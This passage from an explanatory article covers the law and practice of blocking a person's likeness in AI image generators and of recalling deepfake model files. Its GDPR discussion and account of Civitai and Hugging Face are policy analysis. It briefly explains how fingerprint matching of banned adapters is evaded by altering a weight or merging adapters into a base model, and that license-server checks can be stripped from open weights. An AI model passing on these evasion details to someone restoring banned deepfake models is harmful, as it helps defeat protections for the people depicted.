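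### Keeping a face in order to block it

The service can block the actor's face only while it keeps a template, which is the stored identity embedding it compares with new pictures.

Article 9 of the GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone uniquely as a special category, which a company generally can't process without explicit consent or another specific exception. The actor can give that consent for the block alone. The company should then store the biometric template separately and use it only for the block, not for training. If the actor later withdraws this consent too, the company has to delete the template, which ends the block.

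The other people in the uploads are a harder problem, because the service has to measure a face to tell whether it is the actor's. In its 2020 guidelines on video surveillance, the EDPB considered the similar case of a hotel that uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have given explicit consent, but the EDPB concluded that this would still be unlawful unless all the other guests whose faces the system scans had also consented.

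By the same reasoning, a service in the EU couldn't rely on the actor's consent to measure the faces in everyone else's photographs. It could ask users to agree, but they can't give explicit consent for the friends in a group picture. Deleting each measurement within a second would reduce the risk to those people, but measuring their faces would still count as processing their data. Legislators could solve this by expressly permitting face matching to prevent unwanted replicas, with strict limits on other uses. Without such a law, a company has a legal reason not to offer the most effective kind of block.

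Companies' other privacy promises can also rule out blocking. Google promises not to use avatar recordings to identify anyone, so it can't use them to spot a user's face in a stranger's upload. HeyGen can't use its verification data for this either, because it deletes the data within minutes.

Sora's original design needed no list of people who had refused, because the app blocked realistic people by default and made exceptions for those who proved that a face was their own. HeyGen similarly compares the submitted footage with a separate recording of the person giving consent. Each check compares one person with one recording, so errors don't multiply as they do with a block list, and the company can delete the measurements immediately. The person must still agree to the comparison, but people who want to stay out of the service don't have to give it anything.

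The default block also stops lawful satire and many harmless requests, such as animating a photograph of a grandparent who has died. In March 2026, OpenAI began accepting a user's word that others had consented, which shows the commercial appeal of relaxing such a rule.

### Copies on other people's computers

A company can apply these checks only to models it runs itself. The deepfake adapters and other files that Hawkins and colleagues counted had about 430 downloads each on average. If a typical file were of the actor, recalling it would mean finding hundreds of mostly anonymous people and everyone they had passed it to.

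Most of the adapters were on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Its rules already prohibited sexual images of real people, and people could ask it to remove models that depicted them. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models and images made to depict real people, including harmless ones. The ban was much broader than anything one person could have obtained by asking. It made the adapters harder to find and removed the site's incentives for making new ones.

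In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that users organizing on the chat service Discord had already moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a larger site that hosts AI models of all kinds. An adapter is small enough to upload in minutes, so a volunteer can restore a deleted collection much faster than the people depicted can send removal requests.

Websites could share digital fingerprints of banned files, as they already do for known abuse images. That would stop exact copies, but changing a single weight gives the file a different fingerprint. A user can also merge an adapter into a general model by adding its correction to the original weights, which leaves no separate adapter to detect. A host could instead run each uploaded model and check whether it produces a protected person's face. It would need a face template for every protected person, and it would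 have to guess which prompts produce the face, since the creator can choose a meaningless trigger word.

General models are just as hard to recall. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Other users had already copied the model, and it remained available on the same site under a different account. The deletion also had no effect on the many derived models that contained the original weights.

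The license for early versions of Stable Diffusion required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, and it reserved the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely. But the model runs offline and has no way to receive such a restriction. A user who ignored the update clause would be breaking the contract, but the developer would probably never find out.

Developers could release a model that runs only after checking with their server, which would let them switch it off later. But a skilled user who has the weights can usually remove the check, and a model that needs the developer's permission to run loses much of the appeal of open weights. Recall is feasible if the company has kept the model on its own servers and never released the weights.

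The company that published an early model with the actor's face can still delete its own copy, warn known recipients and release a replacement. An order like those the FTC has issued could require it to destroy every copy in its possession, and likeness law may help the actor against people who publish fakes. The actor has to ask websites one at a time to remove downloaded copies, and start again when someone uploads the file elsewhere.
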